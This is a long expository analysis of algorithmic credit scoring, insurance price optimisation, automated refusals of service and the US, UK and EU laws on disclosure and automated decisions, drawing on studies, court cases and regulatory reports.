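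Switching to a more flexible model can hurt one racial group more than another even if the model doesn't detect race. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high debts, and their true default rates are 2%, 2% and 8%. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 1%, 4% and 7%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so borrowers with medium debts look safer, while those with low or high debts look riskier. If a larger share of one racial group has low or high debts, a larger share of that group loses from the switch, even though race has no influence on default.

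The random forest may instead infer race from the permitted facts and use it to predict default, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. To compare the two explanations, they first added race to the logistic model and then replaced that model with a random forest. Adding race accounted for less than 10% of the total gain in accuracy. Other ways of dividing the gain attributed more of it to race, nearly a third on one measure, but always attributed most of it to flexibility.

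These percentages are shares of the gain in accuracy, not of the gap between racial groups. Using only the permitted facts, either kind of model could tell a Black or Hispanic borrower from another borrower about 75% of the time, according to slides that Fuster and colleagues presented in 2020.

The researchers then simulated a market in which competing lenders charge each borrower the rate at which the lender breaks even, and refuse borrowers for whom no such rate exists. The table shows the share of borrowers approved and the difference, in percentage points, between approved borrowers' average rate and the market average.

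| Group | Approved, logistic | Approved, random forest | Rate, logistic | Rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The random forest approved more people in every group, and Black borrowers gained the most. But the gap between the average interest rates of Black and white borrowers grew from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. Part of this increase comes from the people whom only the random forest approved. The Black and Hispanic borrowers among them had previously been refused, and they paid about one point more than the market average, which raised their groups' averages. A regulator that looked only at rates would therefore count their approval as a harm.

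The loans date from the years after the financial crisis, and lenders now have stronger models and more data. The simulation also leaves out willingness to pay, since its lenders make no profit. A lender with little competition could use a better model to raise rates for borrowers who could not get a loan elsewhere.

### Thin credit files

A better model can't make up for missing information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit reports of 50 million Americans, linked to data on their homes, incomes and mortgage lenders. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, on mortgage applicants.

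Blattner and Nelson looked at how refused mortgage applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, repayment of such debts closely tracked repayment of the mortgage.

The score predicted default 7% to 9% less accurately for minority and low-income applicants than for others. The difference hardly shrank when the researchers trained a separate model for each group or gave minority borrowers more weight, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of inputs. This suggests that the difference does not arise mainly because the model is not allowed to use race and learns mostly from the majority.

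The data were a bigger problem. Some people have a "thin file", with few loans or only a few years of history. Differences in what the files contained, including past defaults and the variety of accounts, explained roughly half the gap in accuracy. Lenders judge a reliable borrower with a thin file largely by averages, as in Phelps's theory.

Blattner and Nelson modeled lenders' decisions and estimated that the gap in approval rates would shrink by about half if scores were equally precise for everyone. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom a fully efficient lender would already have accepted. The estimate leaves out interest rates and relies on assumptions about the shape of the risk, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

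A thin credit file can also stay thin, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Banning lenders from using a type of data would not help her. They would need to learn more about her, perhaps from her rent payments, which would give her less privacy.

### Price optimisation and Allstate's plan

Insurers predict claims much as lenders predict default. Some also adjust the premium according to how likely the customer is to leave, a practice known as price optimisation. The insurer that charged group B an extra $30 because drivers in that group compared few quotes was doing this. Nearly every US state requires premiums to be based on costs, so an insurer would struggle to defend such a charge to a regulator.

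The best evidence of this practice comes from a plan that Allstate, a large US insurer, filed in Maryland in 2013. Allstate had built a new risk model, and by its estimates nearly all of the company's 93,000 customers in the state were paying the wrong premium. Allstate proposed to move each customer only part of the way to the premium the model calculated, saying this would limit cancellations by customers shocked at the change. In response to regulators' questions, it submitted thousands of pages that included figures for every customer. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed these figures together with Consumer Reports.

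Under the algorithm, which contained dozens of variables, a customer who was due an increase and already paid more than about $1,900 for six months could face a rise of up to 20%. The Markup found that customers who paid less faced a limit of about 5%, even if the risk model gave them the same ideal price. Allstate limited all decreases to half a percent. The table shows six-month premiums for three of the women affected.

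| Customer | Current premium | Change due to risk | Change proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 42, Baltimore County | $3,611 | +$1,165 | +$706 |
| Aged 42, Baltimore County | $1,885 | +$1,167 | +$86 |
| Aged 45, Millersville | $1,500 | −$807 | −$3 |

The clearest evidence of overcharging is the withheld discounts, rather than the large increases for big spenders on what The Markup called a "suckers list". The first woman would still have paid less than the risk model recommended, though she was treated worse than the second, who would have received a much bigger subsidy. The woman in Millersville would have paid $1,497 for insurance that Allstate's model priced at $693. The large increases applied to only 1,831 policies, while the withheld discounts came to more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

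Allstate said that it wanted to "minimize customer disruption". That would explain why it limited sudden increases in premiums but not why it limited decreases, since few customers would cancel because their premium had fallen too fast.

Maryland rejected the plan in 2014 because it treated customers with the same risk differently. Allstate said it had withdrawn the plan, and called the investigation misleading because the plan never took effect. But its filings in at least ten other states mentioned a similar "retention model". The Markup could not tell whether those models worked the same way, because only the Maryland filing contained data on each customer. The Markup (2022) reported that customers in California later accused Allstate of overcharging loyal drivers by $1 billion, in a case that went to mediation in early 2022.

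Even a regulator with the right to see an insurer's prices may not learn how the insurer sets them. Rich Piazza, the chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, said insurers don't lie to regulators, but they don't tell them things "unless you ask the right set of questions". New Mexico approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it, and state officials did not know whether the filing contained a retention model.

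It is also unclear how common price optimisation was. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, which sells price optimisation software, 45% of large car insurers in the US and Canada said they used some form of the practice. Earnix had an interest in making it look normal. By 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued statements prohibiting it.

### Car insurance and ethnicity in the UK

In March 2022 the UK charity Citizens Advice reported that drivers in areas where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities paid at least £280 a year more for car insurance than drivers in mainly white areas. It found no significant difference in price between people of different ethnicities in the same postcode. Crime, road accidents and deprivation did not seem to explain the gap between areas. The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices.

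Both statements can be true, because a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The gap could still reflect costs the charity did not measure, such as fraud or expensive repairs. Insurers' claims records for each postcode would show how much of the gap those costs explain, but not how much people of each ethnicity pay, because UK insurers do not generally ask customers for their ethnicity.

### The UK ban on charging for loyalty

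The FCA has banned price walking, in which insurers raise premiums each year for customers who renew. Before the ban, it found that about six million home and car insurance customers were losing out because they did not shop around, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*. It also found that these customers would save about £1.2 billion a year, or about £200 each, if they paid the average premium for their risk. Those who paid high prices tended to know less about insurance and care less about price, Mondaq (2019) reported.

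Since January 2022, insurers may not charge renewing customers more than equivalent new customers. The FCA predicted that insurers would withdraw their cheapest introductory offers, raising prices for new customers. People who switched every year might therefore pay more. But the FCA expected average prices to fall as competition improved, and it forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years.

In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions for the FCA. They collected records of about 10% of customers from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering 2019 to early 2024.

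| Average premium | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

New customers' prices rose by about a quarter in both markets. In home insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices fell from £95 to £49. In motor insurance it grew from £21 to £109, with new customers paying more. The FCA counts this as a success too, because drivers who stay with an insurer make fewer claims on average and so were paying too much for their risk before the ban. Insurers' expected profit margins, which account for claims, still rise the longer a customer stays, but much less steeply than before.

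These averages can't show whether the ban lowered prices overall, because repair costs rose sharply in the same years. The ban also covered all insurers from the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues instead compared groups of policies by how steeply the insurer had raised its margins on loyal customers before 2022. If the ban worked, prices for the policies with the steepest increases should have fallen the most relative to other policies.

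By this method, the ban cut motor premiums by an average of £6.63, a little over 1%. That is a saving of about £1.6 billion over ten years, though the estimate ranges from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The original forecast for motor insurance was £2.5 billion. There was no statistically significant effect on the average price of home insurance. The method may also miss part of the benefit or harm, because insurers that had never charged loyal customers more could have changed their prices in response to rivals that had.

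There is therefore much stronger evidence that the ban moved costs from loyal customers to new ones than that it made insurance cheaper. It is also unclear whether cover got better or worse, because average payouts stayed stable and limits on cover rose, but drivers had to pay more of each claim themselves.

The ban also lets insurers take a higher margin from customers who care little about price, as long as new customers of the same kind would pay it too. Such customers tend to stay, which partly explains why margins still rise over time. Most breaches the FCA found were technical errors, such as a system failing to update a customer's details.

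### Markets without such records

A personal price for a pram is in one way easier to judge than an insurance premium. A pram costs a shop about the same whoever buys it, so no one has to work out how much of the price reflects risk. But a regulator can measure the effect of a ban on personal pricing by shops, as the FCA did with its insurance rules, only if it can see what customers paid before and after the ban.

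Some findings on mortgages may not apply to models that use shopping records. Fuster and colleagues found that inferring race added little accuracy, but their models used about a dozen financial facts. A supermarket's purchase records can reveal much more about a person's background, so a model that uses them might rely more on inferring race.

Shops rarely record race, so a regulator would have to guess it even with all their sales data. American regulators already guess the race of small-business loan applicants from their surnames and addresses. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that this method often misclassifies Black applicants. These errors mix the groups together, which reduced the measured gaps in approval rates by 43%.

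## Refusal of service: cases and the rights of the person refused

In most markets, a private firm may turn a customer away for any reason the law does not forbid, and it need not give the reason. Most exceptions concern protected characteristics or essential services. US law bars hotels and restaurants from refusing people because of their race or religion, and separate laws cover housing and credit. Innkeepers and public carriers have an old duty to serve anyone who can pay. EU residents have a right to a basic bank account, and US health insurers must accept people who are already ill. Some US states, including Massachusetts, also prohibit landlords from rejecting tenants for receiving public help with the rent.

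### A score that ignored who would pay the rent

Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. She had a housing voucher (a public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent) and references showing that she had paid on time for 16 years. The management company refused her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and told her it did not accept appeals, the Associated Press reported.

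The score was based on her credit history and did not account for her voucher. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented Louis, says that housing authorities pay landlords an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly. At that rate, if the rent is $2,000 a month, a tenant who stops paying her share costs the landlord about $540 a month. A landlord who relies on a score that leaves out the voucher will overestimate how much he could lose.

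Louis sued, and SafeRent argued that it couldn't be liable for discrimination because it only supplied scores and left the decision to landlords, according to Fortune (2024). Louis's lawyers and the US Department of Justice replied that the algorithm still played a role in access to housing, and the judge let those claims go ahead. If SafeRent had won this point, Louis might have had nobody to hold responsible, since the management company had told her that it couldn't override the score.

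The case ended in November 2024 with a $2.275 million settlement, so no court decided whether the score was unlawful. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that, for five years, SafeRent can score an applicant only if the landlord certifies that the applicant does not currently have a voucher.

One group covered by the settlement was Black and Hispanic voucher holders who had been unable to rent in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent score (final order, U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024). A renter whose landlord never mentioned the score would have had little reason to think she belonged to this group.

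### Face recognition in shops

Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to compare shoppers with tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Many of the images were poor-quality ones from security cameras or employees' phones. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted in Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, the aim was to "drive and keep persons of interest out" of the stores.

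When the software reported a match, employees followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The FTC alleged that thousands of these matches were false. The software sometimes flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country, or matched a shopper to someone whose image came from a store thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were.

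Even when the software is fairly accurate, most of the people it flags can be innocent. Suppose 2,000 people enter a shop in a day and one of them is on the list. If the software wrongly matches one innocent shopper in 1,000, it produces about two false alerts for every correct one. Rite Aid could have measured its error rate by checking who the flagged shoppers were. According to the FTC, it did not test the software before using it or track false matches afterwards.

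Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. If it uses such a system again, it must tell customers when it adds them to a watchlist and when it acts against them because of a match. Previously, it had not told customers about the software and had discouraged employees from mentioning it.

Two British cases show that better matching would not remove every error. In 2025 the discount chain Home Bargains ejected Danielle Horan from two shops near Manchester because she was on a watchlist for stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for, the BBC reported. The software had recognised her correctly. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London mistook a shopper, Warren Rajah, for the subject of an alert and threw him out, according to the Guardian.

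### Returns, bookings and roofs

Some American retailers use a company called The Retail Equation to decide whether to accept a return. It scores customers on factors such as how often they return goods, what the goods cost and whether they have a receipt. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that a Best Buy customer who returned some phone cases learned that the chain would not accept any more returns from him for a year. The score is meant to catch people who return stolen or used goods, but a count of returns can't distinguish those people from someone who buys three phone cases and returns the two that don't fit.

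Airbnb, the home-rental site, blocks some bookings it thinks will lead to parties. In 2020 it stopped many American guests under 25 from booking whole homes near where they lived unless they had at least three good reviews. In 2022 it introduced a model in the US and Canada that also considers how long the guest has had an account, the length of the stay and whether it falls on a weekend. A blocked guest can still book a private room or a hotel. The model will sometimes block a person who wants a home nearby for an ordinary reason, such as building work on her own house.

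Home insurers increasingly inspect roofs with aerial photographs, and some use software to look for damage. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a Californian, Cindy Picos, whose insurer dropped her because of photographs it would not show her. She paid for an inspection, which found that the roof would last another ten years, but the insurer did not reverse its decision. Her case is unusual because she could produce independent evidence, whereas a guest accused of planning a party has no comparable way to show what she would have done.

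### Account closures

Banks use software to look for payments that might be money laundering or fraud, and they sometimes close the accounts it flags. The New York Times reported in 2023 on customers who had lost their accounts without explanation, including a bar owner who regularly deposited cash. A legitimate bar's cash deposits can look like money laundering in a bank's records.

If a US bank reports a customer to the government for suspicious activity, federal law forbids the bank from telling her about the report. Banks often don't explain why they closed an account, so a customer can't correct a misunderstanding about where her money came from. The bank may not learn of the mistake either, because the authorities seldom tell it whether a report was justified.

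Politicians have paid more attention to people who lose accounts because of their opinions. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that drop customers for political or religious reasons. The order does little for the bar owner, whose bank did not object to his views. UK rules that took effect in April 2026 go further by making banks give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing new accounts, with exceptions where the bank suspects crime.

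### Mistakes that leave no trace

Airbnb said that unauthorised parties fell by 35% in Australia, where it first tried its model. That figure does not measure how many harmless guests the model turned away.

Suppose a booking site receives 10,000 requests, and 100 of them would lead to a party. Its model blocks 500 requests, including 60 of those 100. Parties fall by 60%, but the site also refuses 440 people who would have caused no trouble.

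The site may be content with this. If an ordinary booking earns it $100 and a party costs it $5,000, the model saves the site $300,000 in party costs and loses it $44,000 in earnings from ordinary bookings. Under the cut-off rule that lenders use, the site should refuse anyone whose chance of holding a party is above about 2%. The average chance among the blocked guests is 12%.

Some of these refusals, however, cost the site money. Suppose the model blocked 200 of the 500 only because their accounts were new, and just two of them would have held a party. Accepting all 200 would have earned $19,800 and cost $10,000, so the site loses $9,800 by refusing them. It can't see this loss because it has no record of how the refused guests would have behaved. Its records show only that 0.4% of the bookings it accepted led to a party, compared with 1% before it used the model, so the model appears to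 be working.

Researchers call this gap in the records selective feedback, and lenders have it too. Like a lender, the site could accept one in ten blocked requests at random to learn more. This test would lead to about six parties in other people's homes and cost the site an average of $25,600. Only about 20 of the guests accepted would have new accounts, too few to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk with any confidence. A bank has even less freedom to experiment with customers it suspects of laundering money.

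Complaints are a cheaper source of evidence, and the law can encourage them. A customer can complain usefully only if she knows that a firm refused her and what information it used.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

Two federal laws give some customers this information in an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. In the pram example, the woman would learn that the lender turned her down because of missed payments. The law would not require the shop that showed her a price of $340 to tell her anything.

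Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a firm that refuses someone a loan, an insurance policy, a job or a tenancy because of a report from an outside agency must name the agency. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. But the act generally doesn't require a landlord to explain the decision. A renter in Louis's position could find out that a score from SafeRent had counted against her without learning that the score ignored her voucher.

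Many scores fall outside both laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to reports that an agency supplies for certain purposes, not to a firm's records of its own dealings with a customer. Airbnb can therefore judge guests by their past stays without sending a notice. It is uncertain whether the act covers a photograph of a roof, which describes a building rather than a person. Return scores come from an outside company, but it is disputed whether the act covers a decision to refuse a refund.

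### Automated decisions in the European Union

In EU law, a person's rights depend on how the firm makes its decision, whatever it sells. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

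A lender could try to avoid these duties by acting on a score that another company calculates. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German woman was refused a loan because of information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it called the details a trade secret. Like SafeRent, it said that its clients made the decisions.

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument. It held that a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted the German court's finding that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the CJEU reasoned, nobody could explain it, because the agency would have no duty to do so and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several can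 still say that it does not draw strongly on it, and an outsider would need to see many of the bank's decisions to check this.

A second case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The contract would have cost €10 a month. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that she was refused despite a good credit score.

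The court held that she could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The agency does not have to disclose its algorithm, and a complex formula would not be enough, because few customers could understand it. The court suggested that an agency might explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that it refused her because it had found three addresses in two years, and that she would have passed with one. The customer could then point out that two of the addresses belonged to someone else with the same name.

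According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, if the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. This is stronger than the American notice in one respect, since the agency can't settle the matter by calling its method secret. But the right applies only to automated decisions. Staff made the final decision to eject Horan and Rajah, so Article 22 might not have helped either of them.

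### The EU's AI Act and Colorado's second attempt

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the software before firms use it to refuse anyone. It classes as high-risk those AI systems that judge creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Firms will have to manage the risks of such systems, check the data used to build them and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Private firms' systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Lenders regularly refit their models to new data, so their exemption will largely depend on whether refitting counts as a significant change.

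The European Commission's draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Under that definition, the Austrian phone operator's credit check would probably be high-risk. Systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud are exempt from the rules on credit scoring. Home and car insurance are not on the high-risk list.

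Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024, but repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law drops the old one's requirements to assess and manage risks and relies instead on notices and on rights for people who get a bad result. Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the old law in court and signalled that it would seek to block the new one too. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new law to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*A view from DC*, 2026).

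The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decisions about housing, lending, insurance, jobs, education, health care and essential public services. A firm that refuses someone has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a review by someone with authority to change the result, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A renter could have a false eviction record corrected, for example, but the law would not require anyone to correct the resulting score. The law also treats a much worse price as a refusal if it is likely to prevent the person from getting the service, so a landlord can't avoid the law by demanding a deposit the renter can't afford.

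Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and he must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a problem first. His draft rules of October 2026 kept the January date, but his office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was too vague for firms to rely on in planning, and asked for a delay of at least a year.

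California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They offer more to the people they cover, who can opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. But Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if the software decides without meaningful human involvement, whereas Colorado's law also covers software that merely influences a person's decision. A Californian firm can therefore avoid California's rules by having an employee properly review each case. That might be good for customers if the employee does more than approve the software's recommendations.

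The table applies the federal notice laws and Colorado's new law to the kinds of refusal described above.

| Reason for refusal | Federal notice | Colorado notice from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside score for a tenant | Yes, often without reasons | Yes |
| Face match in a shop | No | No |
| Outside score for returns | Disputed | No |
| Booking site's own model | No | Probably not |
| Aerial photograph of a roof | Uncertain | Mostly left to insurance law |
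| Suspected money laundering | Only if the bank used an outside report | No |

### Why unfair refusals are hard to find

An auditor who suspects a shop of personalising prices can compare the prices it offers two customers, but a person who is refused service has no price to compare and may not even know about the refusal. If a booking site leaves some homes out of her search results, she will probably assume that other people have booked them. An auditor could use pairs of accounts to look for missing homes, but can't easily invent the years of debts, tenancies or bank payments on which other refusals depend.

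Customers' complaints can't fill this gap where the law doesn't require a notice, as with most refusals by shops and booking sites. Regulators could instead make these firms report whom they refuse, as US mortgage lenders already must. The reports would show how many people each firm turned away and perhaps which groups they belonged to, but not how many of them would have paid the rent or left the house in good order.

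## Disclosure rules, and what customers do with them

A US lender that refuses a borrower must give her reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, but a shop that charges her more than its other customers has usually had no such duty. Some lawmakers and regulators now want sellers to disclose personal prices, but would still let sellers charge them.

### New York's notice

In May 2025 New York passed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act as part of its state budget. A seller that uses an algorithm and personal data to set a consumer's price must put this sentence on or near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

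The definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, are broad. An algorithm is any automated process that follows a set of rules, and personal data are any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or device. A shop would have to show the notice to a new parent if it raised the price of a pram because she had bought a cot, and to a customer if it automatically gave her a $10 discount because she had left a pram in her online basket.

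The act protects only people who buy for personal, family or household use, so a website like ZipRecruiter could still charge employers personalized prices without a notice. Insurers and many financial firms are exempt, as are discounts that give existing subscribers a price below their contract price. A ride-hailing app can also use a passenger's location without a notice if it does so only to calculate the fare from the trip's distance and duration.

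Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and she must first send the firm a letter setting a deadline to comply. If the firm misses the deadline, a court can order it to comply and fine it up to $1,000 per violation. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026), notes that the act does not define a single violation. If every display of a price counts, 50,000 page views could cost a shop up to $50 million. But a shop that adds the notice before the deadline would probably pay nothing for the months in which it didn't disclose that its prices were based on personal data.

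### The retailers' free-speech case

The act's formal start date was 8 July 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*. On 2 July the National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued to stop it, arguing that the notice forced its members to make a misleading statement, in breach of the First Amendment's free speech protection. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until 30 days after the court's ruling. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on 8 October, and the act took effect on 10 November, as Insurance Journal reported in *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025).

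The case depended largely on which legal test applied. A law that restricts advertising or other commercial speech must survive "intermediate scrutiny", meaning it must directly advance a substantial public interest without restricting more speech than necessary. A law that makes sellers disclose facts about their own products faces an easier test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Zauderer. The required disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and not unduly burdensome.

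The retailers argued that the notice would mislead shoppers even when it was literally true. Shoppers might think a store had used their income or health records to raise a price, when it had used the contents of their basket to lower it. Rakoff rejected this as speculation in his opinion, reprinted in the National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), and noted that the act requires the notice only when it is accurate.

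The retailers relied on a case in which another federal court had rejected a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer. The law behind that warning used "known" in a technical sense that ordinary shoppers would misunderstand. Rakoff replied that the retailers had not shown that "algorithm" or "personal data" had a similar technical meaning.

Rakoff also rejected the argument that the notice was controversial because people disagree about algorithmic pricing. A seller can state that it uses the practice without saying whether the practice is good. New York restaurants lost a similar argument in 2009, when they objected to printing calorie counts on menus. Rakoff thought the burden was small, since the notice is one sentence and a shop can add its own explanation.

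Rakoff then had to decide whether shoppers had a good enough reason to want the information. In 1996 a federal appeals court had rejected a Vermont rule that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the hormone had no discernible effect on the milk and consumer curiosity was not enough. Personal data, by contrast, affect the price, which is one of the terms of the sale. The retailers cited research suggesting that pricing algorithms lower prices overall, but he pointed out that some customers could still pay more.

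The retailers appealed on 31 October, arguing that Rakoff should have let both sides gather evidence before he decided whether the notice was misleading. This is their best point, because how shoppers understand the notice is a question of fact, and Rakoff dismissed the retailers' account as speculation before they could test it. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) replies that courts routinely choose the legal test without a trial when nobody disputes what a law requires.

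Outside groups have taken sides in the appeal over New York's disclosure law. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the required notice to cigarette warnings. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's undated case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending.

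Laws that do more than require a notice may be easier to challenge. In September 2026 another federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law that barred landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. She held that the recommendations were commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, though she called the decision a "close call". In *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (2026), Devlin thinks the same reasoning could threaten laws that restrict personalized pricing, such as the ban that New York's legislature approved in June.

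### Who shows the notice

Some firms have complied. TechSpot reported that New Yorkers saw the notice on some Black Friday deals in 2025. Uber told the New York Times it was also showing the notice, but called the act "poorly drafted and ambiguous", according to TechCrunch's *New York state law takes aim at personalized pricing*.

The act does not make clear whether some random price tests use personal data to set prices. A site that picks a new random price for every visit uses none. But sites often use a cookie to keep each visitor in the same test group, and a cookie is data linked to a device.

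This could matter for Instacart, which said it assigned shoppers to its price tests at random. On 8 January 2026 the attorney general asked the company for information about those prices. She already had the results of an outside audit to work from, but few shops have been audited this way.

Without an audit, it is hard to tell whether a shop that shows no notice charges everyone the same price or is breaking the law, because its website would look the same in both cases. The attorney general has asked shoppers to report personal prices that lack a notice. But shoppers can do this only if they already suspect that a price is personal, which the notice should have told them.

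### The FTC's proposal

The FTC proposed its own disclosure policy on 19 August 2026. It acknowledged that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances. But it can act against deceptive or unfair practices, and it argues that hiding a personal price may be either.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to her decision. A shopper who sees a pram at $340 may reasonably assume that everyone else sees the same price. If she knew other people saw $300, she might open a private browsing window, try another shop or decide not to buy. A shop could also mislead her about the reason for a personal price. For example, she might believe she was getting a discount for her past purchases when the shop had raised the price because of her income.

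A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC says that a higher personal price may be a substantial injury, and that shoppers may be unable to avoid it if the shop hides the practice. It adds that any benefits of personal prices may be available without secrecy.

The policy applies only where shoppers reasonably expect that a price doesn't depend on their personal data. The FTC thinks they expect this of prices on a shop's shelf or website. It cites surveys showing that Americans know little about how companies use their data, but no survey of what they expect about prices.

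If personal prices became common and widely known, shoppers might stop expecting everyone to pay the same. Notices could contribute to this change, since shoppers would learn from them that prices vary. The change would weaken the FTC's case for disclosure, even though shoppers still couldn't tell which prices were personal.

Where the policy applies, a seller should disclose three things:

- that the price is personal
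- the basis for it, such as an estimate of what the customer is willing to pay
- the types of data behind it, such as her past purchases from the same shop

The FTC says that calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead shoppers because the phrase leaves out too much. The sentence New York requires covers the first item but not the second, and it describes the data only as "personal", so a shop could comply with New York's law and still fall short of the FTC's standard.

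The FTC illustrates its concerns with hypothetical cases. In one, a grocery chain charges more for milk because several children live in the customer's home. In another, a ride-hailing company charges a passenger more because she has no rival apps on her phone. In a third, a shop charges more for security cameras because court records show that the customer was recently a crime victim. None of the examples involves a discount, although discounts account for much of the variation in what Uber and Lyft passengers pay.

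Even a final version of the statement would not bind the public or the FTC. The agency would still have to prove in each case that the seller broke an existing law. The FTC took no position on whether some personal prices are unfair even when the seller discloses everything.

### European rules on notice and consent

Since May 2022, EU Directive 2019/2161 has required online traders to tell consumers before they buy if the price was personalised by automated decision-making. The directive does not set the wording of the notice or require traders to name the data they used or say whether the price is higher than usual. Dynamic prices are exempt if they do not depend on who the customer is. Passenger transport is also exempt, so airlines do not have to give the notice.

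Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR already requires more. Suppose a shop recognises a regular customer by her login, sees that she has an expensive phone and buys expensive brands, and adds 10% to all her prices. The shop is processing her personal data, so it must tell her the specific purpose. A vague statement about "better personalized services" is unlikely to be enough.

The shop also needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR lists, and her consent is the only one that fits. The ground for data needed to carry out a contract covers her address, which the shop needs to deliver a pram. It doesn't cover data used to add 10% to the price, because the shop can deliver the pram without doing that. The shop could also claim a "legitimate interest" in higher profits, but Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that personal prices are hardly necessary for that interest, and that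 the customer's interests would generally outweigh it. They cite European data protection authorities, which have taken a similar view of price discrimination.

A shop that broke these rules could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that they knew of no website that told customers about personalised prices or asked for their consent. So European shops were either not personalising prices or doing so illegally.

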